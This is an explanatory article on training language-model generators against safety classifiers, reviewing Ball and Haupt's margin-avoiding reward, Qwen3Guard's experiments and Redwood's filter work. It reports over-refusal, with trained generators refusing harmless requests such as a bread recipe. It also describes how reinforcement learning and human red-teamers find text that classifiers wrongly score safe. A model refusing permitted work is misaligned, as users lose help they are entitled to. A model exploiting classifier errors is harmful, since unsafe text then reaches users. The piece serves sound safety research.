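# Training text generators against safety classifiers: does using the prompt help or hurt?

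## What does it mean to train a generator against a safety classifier?

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a piece of text is to be unsafe. Companies that run chatbots often place one between the user and the generator, the language model that writes the responses, and block any response that scores too high. Developers can also train the generator against the classifier. In this training, the generator writes responses, the classifier scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the generator to make low-scoring responses more likely. The classifier is not changed.

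The user's prompt also carries information about safety. A question about explosives calls for different handling than a question about bread, and a developer could adjust the reward to reflect that. Ball and Haupt (2025) tried one version of this on four open models in *Don't Walk the Line*. All four models became less helpful, and three became more harmful.

### One request through a filtered system

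A user sends a prompt, x. The generator samples a response, y, by drawing one token (a word or word fragment) at a time from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. The classifier then gives the response a score t(x,y) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the response is unsafe. If the score is below a threshold, which Ball and Haupt set at 0.5, the user sees the response. Otherwise, the system discards the response and returns a fixed refusal.

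*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's first guard model, includes an example that shows why the filter checks responses. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is a harmless question. The generator replies that the user should go to the zoo and steal one, which falls under the classifier's category for criminal planning. Suppose the classifier gives this reply a score of 0.97. The system discards it and shows the user a refusal instead.

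To the user, that refusal may look much like one the generator wrote. Ball and Haupt therefore evaluate the generator and the filter together, as a compound system, by what the user sees. The system could in principle become safer even if the generator wrote more dangerous text than before, as long as the filter caught all of it. It could also be useless if the generator were very cautious.

### How a guard model produces a score

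Ball and Haupt use Llama Guard 2 as their classifier. It is an eight-billion-parameter language model that Meta fine-tuned from Llama 3 solely for safety classification and released in 2024. Given a conversation and a list of eleven hazard categories, it writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories that the text violates.

The classifier provides a numerical score as well as a one-word verdict. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The score is the probability that the classifier assigns to "unsafe" as its first token. Meta describes this procedure in the model card and applies a threshold of 0.5 to get a yes-or-no decision. Scoring takes little compute because the classifier needs to produce only one token for each response.

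In the Hugging Face discussion *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*, opened by ctdfuji, a user posted two examples of the model's output. For a reply telling someone who felt low to go to a bar and get drunk, the model wrote "unsafe" with probability 0.9747. For a reply explaining how to kill a process in Linux, it wrote "safe" with probability 0.9998, so that reply's unsafe score can be at most 0.0002. A programmer who used the probability of whichever word the model wrote would give the Linux reply the higher unsafe score.

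In Ball and Haupt's theoretical model, t(x,y) is the true expected probability that a response is unsafe, given the prompt and the response. Their experiments use the token probability instead. The two may differ, because nothing in the procedure guarantees that nine in ten of the responses scoring 0.9 are unsafe. The score is a usable proxy, but a generator trained on it learns the score rather than the true probability.

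The classifier also makes two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is a safe response that it blocks (overblocking), and a false negative is an unsafe response that it lets through. Lowering the blocking threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse. On Meta's internal test set, Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged 4.0% of safe items. It missed 4.2% of unsafe responses about violent crimes, but 26.3% of those about indiscriminate weapons (chemical, biological, nuclear and the like) and 27.7% of those about self-harm.

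Meta measured these figures on its own data, labelled according to the policy the model was trained to apply. On XSTest, a public test of exaggerated caution, the false positive rate was 8.4%, though Meta warns that the labels in such outside datasets follow different policies. Some of the counted errors are therefore disagreements about what "unsafe" should cover.

Newer guard models still have this problem. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares several of them by F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the model flags. Across seven sets of English responses, Llama Guard 4 averaged 67.5 out of 100, and the team's own four-billion-parameter model averaged 83.7. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the team counted the better of its model's two modes on each test. Even with that score, a generator could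 find many responses that the classifier gets wrong.

### Turning the score into a training signal

A classifier scores a finished response. The score doesn't include a corrected version for the generator to imitate or show which sentence caused the problem. Reinforcement learning suits this situation because it needs only a way to sample responses and a numerical reward for each one.

Ball and Haupt use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second large model alongside the generator to predict how much reward to expect, then compares each response's reward with that prediction. GRPO drops the second model and compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses sampled from the same prompt. The *DeepSeekMath*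 experiments used 64 responses per question, and Ball and Haupt use 8.

For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. If the advantage is positive, the algorithm raises the probability of the response. If it is negative, the algorithm lowers it. Every token in the response gets the same advantage, so one dangerous sentence pulls down the harmless sentences around it. The algorithm also caps the benefit it can gain from changing any token's probability in a single update, to keep one lucky sample from moving the generator too far.

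The simplest reward is r = −t, which gives a response a higher reward when the classifier scores it as safer. If four responses to one prompt score 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, their rewards are −0.1, −0.2, −0.6 and −0.9, with a mean of −0.45 and a standard deviation of about 0.32. Their advantages are roughly +1.09, +0.78, −0.47 and −1.41. Training makes the first two responses more likely and the last two less likely, and pushes hardest against the one that scored 0.9.

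If all four scores are divided by ten, to 0.01, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.09, every response passes the filter easily, and a human reader might see no meaningful difference between them. The advantages don't change, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor as the differences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes this side effect for questions that a model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, where the small spread makes the advantages larger. With a safety score as the reward, GRPO can weight trivial differences between safe responses as heavily as the difference between a safe response and a dangerous one.

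Two further methods limit how much training changes the generator. A KL penalty (named for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another) lowers the training objective as the generator's token probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference model. Low-rank adaptation, the method of *LoRA* (2021), freezes the generator's original weights and trains only small matrices added to its layers. In Ball and Haupt's set-up, this cuts the number of trainable parameters by 99%.

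The KL penalty is important because a safety score doesn't directly measure whether an answer is useful, or even coherent. The penalty is the part of the objective that keeps the generator close to its earlier behaviour. Its strength depends on a coefficient, which was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. Ball and Haupt report that they kept KL regularisation in their runs, but they list no coefficient for GRPO, only one of 0.05 for a side experiment with PPO. The published settings are therefore not enough to show how much their result depends on the penalty.

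### Three places where the prompt can enter

The generator always receives the prompt, because it could not answer without it, but the safety system may not. "Using the prompt" can mean three different things for the safety system.

The prompt can be part of the classifier's input. Inan and colleagues built the original Llama Guard to classify either prompts or responses, depending on a few words in the instruction. A prompt and its response get different labels often enough to matter. Their annotators labelled 13,997 prompts and the responses to them, and marked 7,228 prompts but only 6,550 responses as safe. At least 678 safe prompts therefore received an unsafe response, as in the tiger example.

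A safety classifier can see the prompt even when it judges only the response. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives a template for Llama Guard 2 in which a developer classifies a response by filling in the user's message followed by the generator's reply. The template ends with an instruction to assess only the last message from the agent. To classify a prompt, the developer must leave out the reply. The code example in the model card passes in the user's question about Linux together with the answer.

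Ball and Haupt's "guard-only" reward uses only the safety classifier's score, t(x,y). It equals −t(x,y) when the score is below 0.5 and −(1 − t(x,y)) otherwise. This reward seems to use the prompt already, as context for judging the response, but it lacks a separate verdict on the prompt. Ball and Haupt include the prompt x in the score's notation and describe the score as the probability that a "prompt-output pair" is unsafe. When they introduce the prompt-aware alternative, they write that their reward so far "only operates on the model completions", which a reader could take to mean that it ignores the prompt. Their code may pass the classifier only the response, but that would contradict their description of the score and depart from Meta's template.

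A separate verdict can serve as a filter at deployment. Meta notes that developers can apply its guard models to the input as well as to the output. An input filter scores the prompt before the generator writes anything, and if the prompt looks unsafe, the user gets a refusal. This needs no change to the generator. It would not help with the tiger example, where the prompt was innocent, and it would also turn away users whose alarming question had a good, safe answer. Ball and Haupt's system has no input filter, so every prompt reaches the generator and the check comes afterwards.

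The remaining option is to use the prompt's classification in the rule that turns scores into rewards, as Ball and Haupt's prompt-aware reward does. The guard model classifies the prompt without the response, and the resulting score, t_p(x), determines whether a response gets a higher reward for looking safe or for looking unsafe. This score is used only during training, so it affects users only through what the generator learns to write.

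GRPO tightly limits what such a rule can do, because all the responses in a group answer the same prompt and so share the same prompt score. If a developer subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the prompt is unsafe, the group's average falls by the same amount and the penalty cancels. Doubling the whole reward on unsafe prompts cancels too, because the standard deviation also doubles. A prompt score can affect the advantages only by changing how the responses to a single prompt compare, and the crudest way to do that is to reverse their order.

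## Why not simply train the generator to pass the filter?

The simplest reward, −t, is rejection-minimising: it teaches a generator to write responses that the filter lets through. It suits a developer who trusts the score t and cares only about avoiding unsafe text, since they will want t to be as low as possible.

Ball and Haupt object that this training "often pushes the model toward producing samples near the classifier's decision boundary". Suppose a generator answers a dangerous request with a response that scores 0.9. The filter blocks it, so nobody is harmed. Training then changes the response until it scores 0.45. The reward has gone up, but the user now sees a response that has a 45% chance of being unsafe. Just above the threshold, the filter blocks every response that scores 0.55, even though 45% of those are safe.

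### Redwood Research's two-stage plan

In 2021, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, planned to train a generator against its own filter. It chose a small task, which was to continue three sentences of fan fiction with a fourth in which nobody got hurt. In the first stage, the team would train a classifier to recognise injuries, then draw sentences from the generator until one passed. Since this could take many draws, the second stage would use reinforcement learning, with the classifier as the reward, to train a single generator whose sentences passed without repeated draws.

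*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports the first stage. Its system blocked every sentence that scored above about 0.002, whereas Ball and Haupt block at 0.5. On ordinary test items, the final classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 that described an injury and flagged 24.5% of the harmless ones. These false alarms hardly mattered, because the system could always generate another sentence. Human judges preferred filtered sentences to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

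The team dropped the second stage because it had concluded that training the generator would mostly save computing time, and that ordinary reinforcement learning followed by a low-compute filter would save nearly as much.

Redwood's strict threshold would weaken the objection to −t if the classifier's scores were accurate. A sentence scoring just under 0.002 would then have about a 1 in 500 chance of describing an injury, so a generator that wrote many such sentences would cause little concern. Ball and Haupt's system can't easily use such a strict threshold, because it returns a refusal instead of drawing another response. If its filter flagged a quarter of harmless responses, users would get refusals in their place. Ziegler and colleagues also leave open whether such strict thresholds would work outside story completion.

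### What should a filtered generator write?

Redwood wanted the filtered system to write about as well as the unfiltered one. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, turn that wish into a definition. Let a(y) be the original generator's probability of writing y, and let b(y) be 1 if y passes the filter and 0 if it doesn't. The ideal distribution is

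$$g(y) \propto a(y)\,b(y)$$

g removes every output that fails the filter and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. It has the smallest KL divergence from the original of any distribution whose outputs always pass.

Suppose a generator can give three responses to a prompt, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and unsafe scores 0.05, 0.45 and 0.95. A filter that rejects scores above 0.5 removes only the third. The ideal distribution, which passes the filter and otherwise stays as close as possible to the generator's old behaviour, gives the other two responses probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. A generator that matches it therefore keeps the borderline response and gives it more often, 37.5% of the time instead of 30%.

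Fine-tuning can't reach this ideal in general. It never lowers the probability of a response to exactly zero, so some failures remain possible and the developer still needs the filter. Kim and colleagues also prove a stronger result, assuming P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. They imagine a generator that writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a filter that checks the solution. A token-by-token generator that matched g would have to write only puzzles that have solutions, so its probabilities would reveal which puzzles are solvable, and no efficient generator could provide that information.

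Their alternative is to train a generator a′ that approximates g and to keep drawing from it until a response passes. If g′ is the distribution of what comes out of the filter, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,a') = \mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,g') - \log(\text{acceptance rate})$$

The last term shrinks to zero as more responses pass the filter. The term before it measures how far the filtered output has drifted from the ideal. Training only to reduce rejections raises the acceptance rate but does not limit the drift. For example, a generator that answered every prompt with the same safe sentence would always pass the filter but would be useless.

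In one experiment, Kim and colleagues required a 30-token text to contain the word "amazing". The original generator produced such a text in 0.23% of draws. Training it towards g raised this to 41.6%, with little drift. Simply telling the generator to use the word also raised the acceptance rate, but the texts became less varied and the word tended to appear near the start.

A filter that searches for a word can always tell correctly whether the word is there, but safety classifiers are often wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method can still produce undesirable text if the filter misclassifies it. The ideal distribution treats a response scoring 0.49 as fully acceptable, and Ball and Haupt's argument starts from the fact that such a response may be unacceptable.

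### Why the threshold is the worst place to be

In the October 2025 version of their paper, Ball and Haupt put a value on each outcome. If the system shows a response, the user gains u, and society loses 1 if the response is unsafe. The expected value is u − t. If the system blocks a response that was safe, the user loses λ. Blocking an unsafe response counts as zero, so the expected value of blocking is −λ(1 − t). With a threshold τ, the utility of the whole system is

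$$U(t)=\begin{cases}u-t & t<\tau\\ -\lambda(1-t) & t\ge\tau\end{cases}$$

With u fixed, utility falls as t rises from zero to the threshold, because more of the responses that users see are unsafe. Once t passes the threshold, utility rises with t, because fewer of the blocked responses were safe. Utility is therefore lowest just below or just above the threshold.

The version revised for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, generalizes the argument so that it does not depend on particular values of u and λ. U₀(t) is the expected utility of showing a response with score t, and U₁(t) is the expected utility of blocking it. Theorem 1 shows that system utility is lowest at the threshold when U₀ falls with t and U₁ rises. The system shows responses that score below the threshold, where a lower score can only help, and blocks those that score above it, where a higher score can only help.

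Proposition 1 concerns when the two curves slope this way. Let p(t) be the true probability that a response scoring t is unsafe. Each curve is then an average over the safe and unsafe cases:

$$U_0(t)=(1-p)\,v_{\text{shown, safe}}+p\,v_{\text{shown, unsafe}}$$

$$U_1(t)=(1-p)\,v_{\text{blocked, safe}}+p\,v_{\text{blocked, unsafe}}$$

Three conditions are enough. First, showing a safe response must be worth more than showing an unsafe one, so U₀ falls as p rises. Second, blocking an unsafe response must be worth more than blocking a safe one, so U₁ rises as p rises. Third, p must rise with t, so that a higher score means more danger.

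Few people would dispute the two conditions about values. The condition on the score is empirical. Ball and Haupt express it as a monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that the higher a score is, the more common it must be among unsafe responses relative to safe ones. They say there is no reason to expect their method to help if a classifier is far from satisfying this condition.

### Four scores worked through

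The table uses λ = 1 and a threshold of 0.5. For each of four scores, it shows the rejection-minimising reward and the system utility for responses worth 1 and 0 to the user.

| Score t | User sees | Reward −t | Utility if u = 1 | Utility if u = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Response | −0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 0.45 | Response | −0.45 | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| 0.55 | Refusal | −0.55 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
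| 0.95 | Refusal | −0.95 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Below the threshold, the reward −t and system utility agree. Lowering t from 0.45 to 0.05 raises both by 0.40. They conflict only among blocked responses, where raising t from 0.55 to 0.95 lowers the reward by 0.40 but raises utility by 0.40, because an obviously unsafe response is easier to block correctly.

The two ends are far from equal when u = 1. A safe response that reaches the user yields 0.95, while a correctly blocked unsafe response yields −0.05. Theorem 1 establishes only that both ends are better than the nearby threshold. They match only in the last column, where a helpful answer is worth nothing. That column is Ball and Haupt's guard-only reward, so a generator trained on it earns as much for a blatantly unsafe response as for a clearly safe one.

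A related problem arises with the October version's main training reward, which is u − t below the threshold and u + t above it. Ball and Haupt describe this as the utility formula with λ = 1, "up to constants", but it adds u + 1 to the formula only for blocked responses. If a reward model rated two responses equally at u = 1, the one with t = 0.05 would receive 0.95 and the one with t = 0.95 would receive 1.95. GRPO doesn't cancel the extra amount, because only some of the responses in a group receive it.

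With the example's values, the filter itself also looks like a bad idea. Showing the response that scores 0.95 would yield 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, slightly more than the −0.05 from blocking it. In this model, the best threshold is (u + λ)/(1 + λ), which equals 1 in the example and 0.5 only if u = 0. A developer who blocks at 0.5 either implicitly values the average answer at much less than the harm from an unsafe one or is using the wrong threshold.

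### Does −t really leave responses at the margin?

Theorem 1 compares scores on the same side of the threshold, but the objection to −t is about responses that cross it, and crossing is often an improvement. If a response's score falls from 0.95 to 0.45, utility changes from −0.05 to u − 0.45, so the system is worse off only if the new response is worth less than 0.40 to the user. That seems plausible for a request for bomb-making instructions, where a watered-down answer has little legitimate use, but much less plausible for a question about medication doses that merely sounds alarming.

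The generator also has little reason to stop at 0.45, because the reward −t doesn't level off at the threshold. Lowering t from 0.45 to 0.05 raises the reward as much as lowering it from 0.95 to 0.55. In the standard objective with a KL penalty, the best possible generator multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the reward and β is the penalty's coefficient. With β at 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, the odds of a response scoring 0.05 over one scoring 0.45 rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. GRPO rescales its rewards, so this number is only a rough guide, but the pressure to leave the margin is strong.

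Some responses could still get stuck at the threshold, because training might end early or the generator might never sample anything better for a particular prompt. In their summary for lay readers, Ball and Haupt make the more modest claim that training against the filter produces "some answers" at the edge, which is easier to believe than a general drift towards it.

The number of responses near the threshold matters too. With accurate scores, a response at 0.45 is nine times as likely to be unsafe as one at 0.05. If there are more than nine times as many responses at 0.05, most of the unsafe text that reaches users will come from those responses. In the revised paper, between 80% and 100% of the base models' scores already lay outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9, so few responses were near the threshold.

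The classifier also gets some responses badly wrong. If it gives a dangerous response a score of 0.02, the filter lets it through, and training with either −t or a reward for avoiding the margin makes that response more likely. Ball and Haupt list this among their limitations. They use a separate language model to judge the results, which is meant to catch such cases, but they accept that it may miss some.

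Redwood's project provides examples of such errors. In one passage quoted by Ziegler and colleagues, a character insists that he is fine, and a friend tells him to look at his hand. He asks what about it, and the friend replies, "It's your only one!" Their first classifier let this through. People using the team's rewriting tool took 13 minutes on average to find a failure like this in the first classifier, and 26 minutes after the team had trained it on earlier failures. Later, a team member spent about 40 minutes finding a plainly violent passage that the classifier rated as having a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, low enough to pass even Redwood's very strict threshold.

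These people were looking for the filter's mistakes and could write whatever they liked. A generator in training samples only text it was already somewhat likely to write. But reinforcement learning rewards any text that gets a low score, including text the filter scores low by mistake, and it does so over thousands of prompts.

### What experiments have measured

Ball and Haupt's main tables compare their trained generators with the untrained base models behind the same filter. They also compare them with generators trained on the reward model alone. They argue that the rejection-minimising reward, −t, does worse than theirs, but they report no generator trained on it in the main text.

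It is also unclear how common that reward is. Their abstract calls reducing the probability of being filtered "a common strategy", but their introduction makes a different complaint, that current approaches align models independently of their safety classifiers. Some developers do something close to −t, but only on part of their data. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) takes its safety reward from a moderation service that scores harmfulness between 0 and 1, but only for harmful prompts. Harmless and ambiguous prompts get a reward for completing the task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, describes safety training on a mixture of harmless, borderline and harmful requests, with a judge that takes the context into account.

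The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a closer test. The Qwen Team trained a four-billion-parameter generator on harmful prompts only, with a reward of 1 if the guard model labelled both the generator's reasoning and its final answer "safe" and 0 otherwise. This reward should be more likely than −t to leave responses barely passing, since passing by a wider margin doesn't increase it.

The generator learned to refuse. With its reasoning mode off, the share of responses that a separate, much larger language model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, and refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all of them, the generator refused at least about 130 of the harmless requests. Its scores on mathematics and coding tests barely changed, so it had not lost its general ability to answer questions.

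The Qwen Team didn't report how close the responses came to the guard model's cut-off, but if many had been borderline, an independent judge would probably have found more than 0.3% of them unsafe. Every training prompt was harmful, so a refusal was always a safe choice. A generator trained on −t with ordinary questions included might behave differently.

The same failure also occurs outside this experiment. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that existing safety training often makes models less helpful on harmless prompts as they become safer against malicious ones. Ball and Haupt's utility formula explains this without relying on the margin. The reward −t leaves out u, the value of the answer to the user, so a refusal that scores 0.01 earns a higher reward than a good answer that scores 0.05. On present evidence, this omission is a better reason to avoid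 −t than the risk that responses will cluster just under the threshold.

A researcher could easily test the claim about the margin by training copies of one base model on −t and on Ball and Haupt's reward, with the same prompts and filter, and then plotting the scores of each copy's outputs.

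## What happens when the classifier's score is the only reward?

In an ablation, Ball and Haupt dropped the usefulness term from their reward, leaving only the term for distance from the filter's threshold, and trained the same four generators again. Three became less harmful and stayed about as helpful as before, but the smallest came to refuse almost everything.

### How Ball and Haupt set up their experiments

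The generators are three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion). Their developers had already trained all four to follow instructions. The same classifier, Llama Guard 2, provides the score during training and acts as the filter during testing.

The 7,880 training prompts include 4,000 jailbreak prompts; 3,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset; and 880 questions from HarmfulQA, a set designed to elicit harmful answers. Each generator goes through the prompts once. Its responses are cut off at 96 tokens, or roughly 70 English words, so the classifier often scores only the opening of an answer.

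After training, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rates the compound system's outputs on separate test prompts, from 1 to 4 for helpfulness and from 0 to 3 for harmfulness. A blocked response isn't sent to GPT-4.1 and automatically gets the worst helpfulness score, 1, and the best harmfulness score, 0.

The judge scores helpfulness under instructions to ignore safety, so a complete guide to committing a crime earns a 4, and a filter that correctly blocks the guide lowers the system's score by three points. A bare refusal from the generator earns a 1, but a refusal that also teaches the user something about safety earns a 2. A drop in helpfulness on harmful prompts can therefore reflect better safety, and a small rise doesn't necessarily mean that the system answers more questions.

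Ball and Haupt weight the results by the training mix, so jailbreak prompts account for about 51% of each average, harmless prompts 38% and harmful questions 11%. Average harmfulness scores are low because most responses score 0. If every harmful response scored 3, a fall in the average from 0.19 to 0.03 would mean the share of harmful responses dropped from about 6% to 1%.

Each generator was trained only once per reward. The significance tests measure variation between prompts, but they can't show how much a second training run would have differed. A difference of a few hundredths between two trained generators is therefore weak evidence, even when it is statistically significant.

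### Three rewards compared

The full reward is

$$R(x,y)=u(x,y)+|t(x,y)-0.5|$$

where u is the output of Skywork-Reward-V2, an eight-billion-parameter reward model. The guard-only reward is $|t-0.5|$, which differs from the rule of −t below the threshold and −(1 − t) above it only by a constant that GRPO cancels. Ball and Haupt also trained each generator on u alone, as a baseline with no safety classifier in the reward.

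Each cell below gives helpfulness, then harmfulness, with the same filter attached.

| Generator | Before training | Full reward | Guard-only | Reward model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.13 / 0.27 | 2.26 / 0.17 | 1.40 / 0.01 | 2.38 / 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.72 / 0.19 | 2.75 / 0.04 | 2.75 / 0.03 | 2.76 / 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.63 / 0.07 | 2.66 / 0.04 | 2.67 / 0.01 | 2.65 / 0.11 |
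| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.77 / 0.14 | 2.71 / 0.03 | 2.80 / 0.05 | 2.79 / 0.05 |

With the full reward, harmfulness fell for all four generators. Helpfulness rose significantly for the 0.5B model and Gemma, and didn't change significantly for the other two. According to the abstract of the February 2026 preprint, the method improves "both the safety and the utility of outputs". Ball and Haupt's claim on the ICML page that it improves safety while "maintaining or improving" utility fits these figures better.

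Guard-only training did at least as well on the three larger generators. Helpfulness rose by 0.03 or 0.04 for each, but only Gemma's rise was statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10% level. Harmfulness fell by 0.17 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 14B model and 0.05 for Gemma, which had the least room to improve. Ball and Haupt note that their theory included a role for the reward model, but these three generators improved without it.

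The averages hide different effects on different prompts. This table shows how much guard-only training changed helpfulness, then harmfulness.

| Prompts | 0.5B | 7B | Gemma 2 9B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −1.90 / −0.02 | +0.06 / 0.00 | +0.06 / 0.00 | +0.04 / 0.00 |
| Harmful | −0.52 / −0.34 | −0.18 / −0.30 | −0.11 / −0.06 | −0.15 / −0.20 |
| Jailbreak | +0.10 / −0.41 | +0.06 / −0.26 | +0.06 / −0.09 | +0.08 / −0.14 |

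The three larger generators answered harmless prompts slightly better than before. This is reassuring, because a generator that was starting to refuse more often would lose points on those prompts first. On harmful questions they became safer and less helpful, which is roughly what a developer should want given how the judge scores helpfulness.

Both measures improved on jailbreak prompts, but the higher helpfulness scores may not reflect more helpful answers. The 0.5B model had almost stopped answering questions, yet its helpfulness on these prompts rose from 1.40 to 1.50. This is probably because refusals with a sentence or two about safety, which score 2, replaced responses that the filter used to block, which score 1. The gains of 0.06 to 0.08 for the larger generators may have the same cause.

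### Why the smallest generator stopped answering

On harmless prompts, the 0.5B model's helpfulness fell from 3.14 to 1.24. With an average that low, at most about 8% of its responses can have earned a 4. Ball and Haupt read the outputs and found that the model was moving towards refusing almost every prompt. They suggest that it lacked the capacity to optimise the reward.

The reward casts doubt on that explanation. A refusal that scores 0.01 earns 0.49 out of a maximum of 0.50, so the 0.5B model did very well on the only measure it was trained on. If it lacked an ability, it was more likely the ability to refuse dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones.

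GRPO can make this problem much worse, because it magnifies trivial differences between the scores of safe responses. Suppose a user asks for a bread recipe, and the generator samples seven recipes that each score 0.002 and one refusal that scores 0.001. The refusal gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each recipe gets −0.38.

Training can reinforce a refusal only if the generator samples one. If a generator refuses a harmless request once in a thousand draws, fewer than 1% of its groups of eight samples will contain a refusal. If it refuses one time in ten, 57% will. A small model that often misreads harmless requests would give the algorithm many more refusals to reinforce, and each update would make the next refusal more likely. Ball and Haupt don't test this, but it would explain why one generator collapsed under a reward that left three others working.

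Adding the reward model prevented the collapse. Under the full reward, the 0.5B model's helpfulness on harmless prompts fell only from 3.14 to 2.96, because the reward model penalized bad answers, such as a refusal to give a bread recipe. The model's small size can't fully explain the collapse, since the 7B model also lost a good deal of helpfulness when Ball and Haupt trained it against weaker classifiers.

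### Did avoiding the margin produce the gains?

The guard-only results give much less support than they seem to for keeping a generator away from the filter's threshold, because training on the reward model alone produced nearly the same results. That reward included no safety classifier and no threshold, yet harmfulness fell from 0.19 to 0.03 for the 7B model and from 0.14 to 0.05 for the 14B model. Guard-only training reached the same harmfulness levels, and helpfulness differed by 0.01 for each model.

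Training with a reward model can make a text generator safer even without a separate safety term. Developers train reward models on comparisons between answers, and if the preferred answer to a dangerous request is usually the cautious one, the reward model will give cautious answers high scores. Whatever the reason, the two larger Qwen models improved just as much without any reward for avoiding the margin, so their results aren't evidence that the margin matters.

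Gemma is the exception. Its harmfulness went from 0.07 to 0.11 after training on the reward model alone, and to 0.01 after guard-only training. The difference is statistically significant and is a good reason to include a safety classifier in the reward. It is weaker evidence about the margin, because a reward of −t also uses the classifier's score and might have worked as well.

The guard-only reward is often equivalent to −t. When all eight responses to a prompt pass the filter, every t is below 0.5, so $|t-0.5|$ equals 0.5 − t. GRPO removes the constant, and each response gets the same advantage as under −t. The two rewards differ only when the filter would block at least one response in the group. Suppose four responses score 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Under −t, they rank in that order from best to worst. Under the guard-only reward, 0.1 and 0.9 tie for first, and 0.4 and 0.6 tie for last.

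The less often the filter blocks a generator's responses, the closer guard-only training comes to training on −t. On the test prompts, the filter blocked 33 responses from the untrained 14B model and 178 from the untrained 0.5B model. The two rewards therefore probably differed most for the 0.5B model, which is the one that collapsed. Much of the 14B model's training may have been the rejection-minimising kind that Ball and Haupt argue against, but the model became safer without losing any helpfulness.

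The full reward adds the distance term to the reward model's score. Compared with using the reward model alone, this lowered Gemma's harmfulness by 0.07. It also lowered helpfulness by 0.12 for the 0.5B model and by 0.08 for the 14B model, both significant, and slightly raised the 0.5B model's harmfulness. It made almost no difference for the 7B model. A developer who already had a reward model would have benefited from adding the distance term with one of the four models.

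Scale may explain some of this. Ball and Haupt did not scale the reward model's output, which has no fixed range, whereas the distance term $|t-0.5|$ can vary by at most 0.5. If eight responses to one prompt differ by several points in u, the distance term barely affects their order. When Ball and Haupt doubled the term's weight for the 7B model, its helpfulness changed from 2.75 to 2.74 and the drop in harmfulness stayed at 0.15. Either the term was still too small to matter, or the reward model was already training the model toward the same behavior.

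The experiments show that a safety classifier's score alone can make a capable generator safer, at least with plenty of harmless prompts in the training mix, but they don't show that the benefit comes from avoiding the margin.

### The Qwen Team's guard-only and hybrid rewards

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also uses the term "guard-only", but for an all-or-nothing reward. The generator, Qwen3-4B, can reason before it answers. Its reward is 1 if the guard model labels both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. Qwen3Guard's labels are safe, controversial and unsafe, so a controversial response also gets 0.

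A reward with only two values gives the algorithm nothing to learn from when all the responses to a prompt get the same value. The Qwen Team therefore sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt before training and kept only the prompts that produced both safe and unsafe responses. That left about 13,700 training examples with reasoning switched on and 6,700 with it off.

The team expected that a reward for safety alone might produce a generator that refuses everything, and designed a hybrid reward to prevent this. Let c be the generator's reasoning, y its answer, and w the helpfulness score from a separate reward model, WorldPM-Helpsteer2. Then

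$$r_{\text{hybrid}}=\begin{cases}\min(-10,\,w) & \text{if } c \text{ or } y \text{ is unsafe}\\ \min(-5,\,w) & \text{if } y \text{ is a refusal}\\ w & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An unsafe response gets a reward of at most −10, however helpful it is, and a refusal gets at most −5. Any other response keeps its helpfulness score.

These numbers determine how much risk the generator should take. Suppose a safe answer would earn w = 0 and the guard model will call the generator's answer unsafe with probability p. Answering earns −10p on average and refusing earns −5, so answering is better when p is below 50%. If a safe answer would earn 5, the break-even point rises to 67%. Under the guard-only reward, refusing earns 1 and answering earns 1 − p on average, so refusing is always at least as good.

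The table shows the results as percentages. A much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, and a separate guard model, WildGuard, each judged safety, and WildGuard also counted refusals. Arena-Hard uses open-ended requests and measures how often a judge prefers the generator's answers. The other tests cover competition mathematics (AIME), programming (LiveCodeBench) and difficult science questions (GPQA).

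| Training | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Arena-Hard | AIME | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off: none | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
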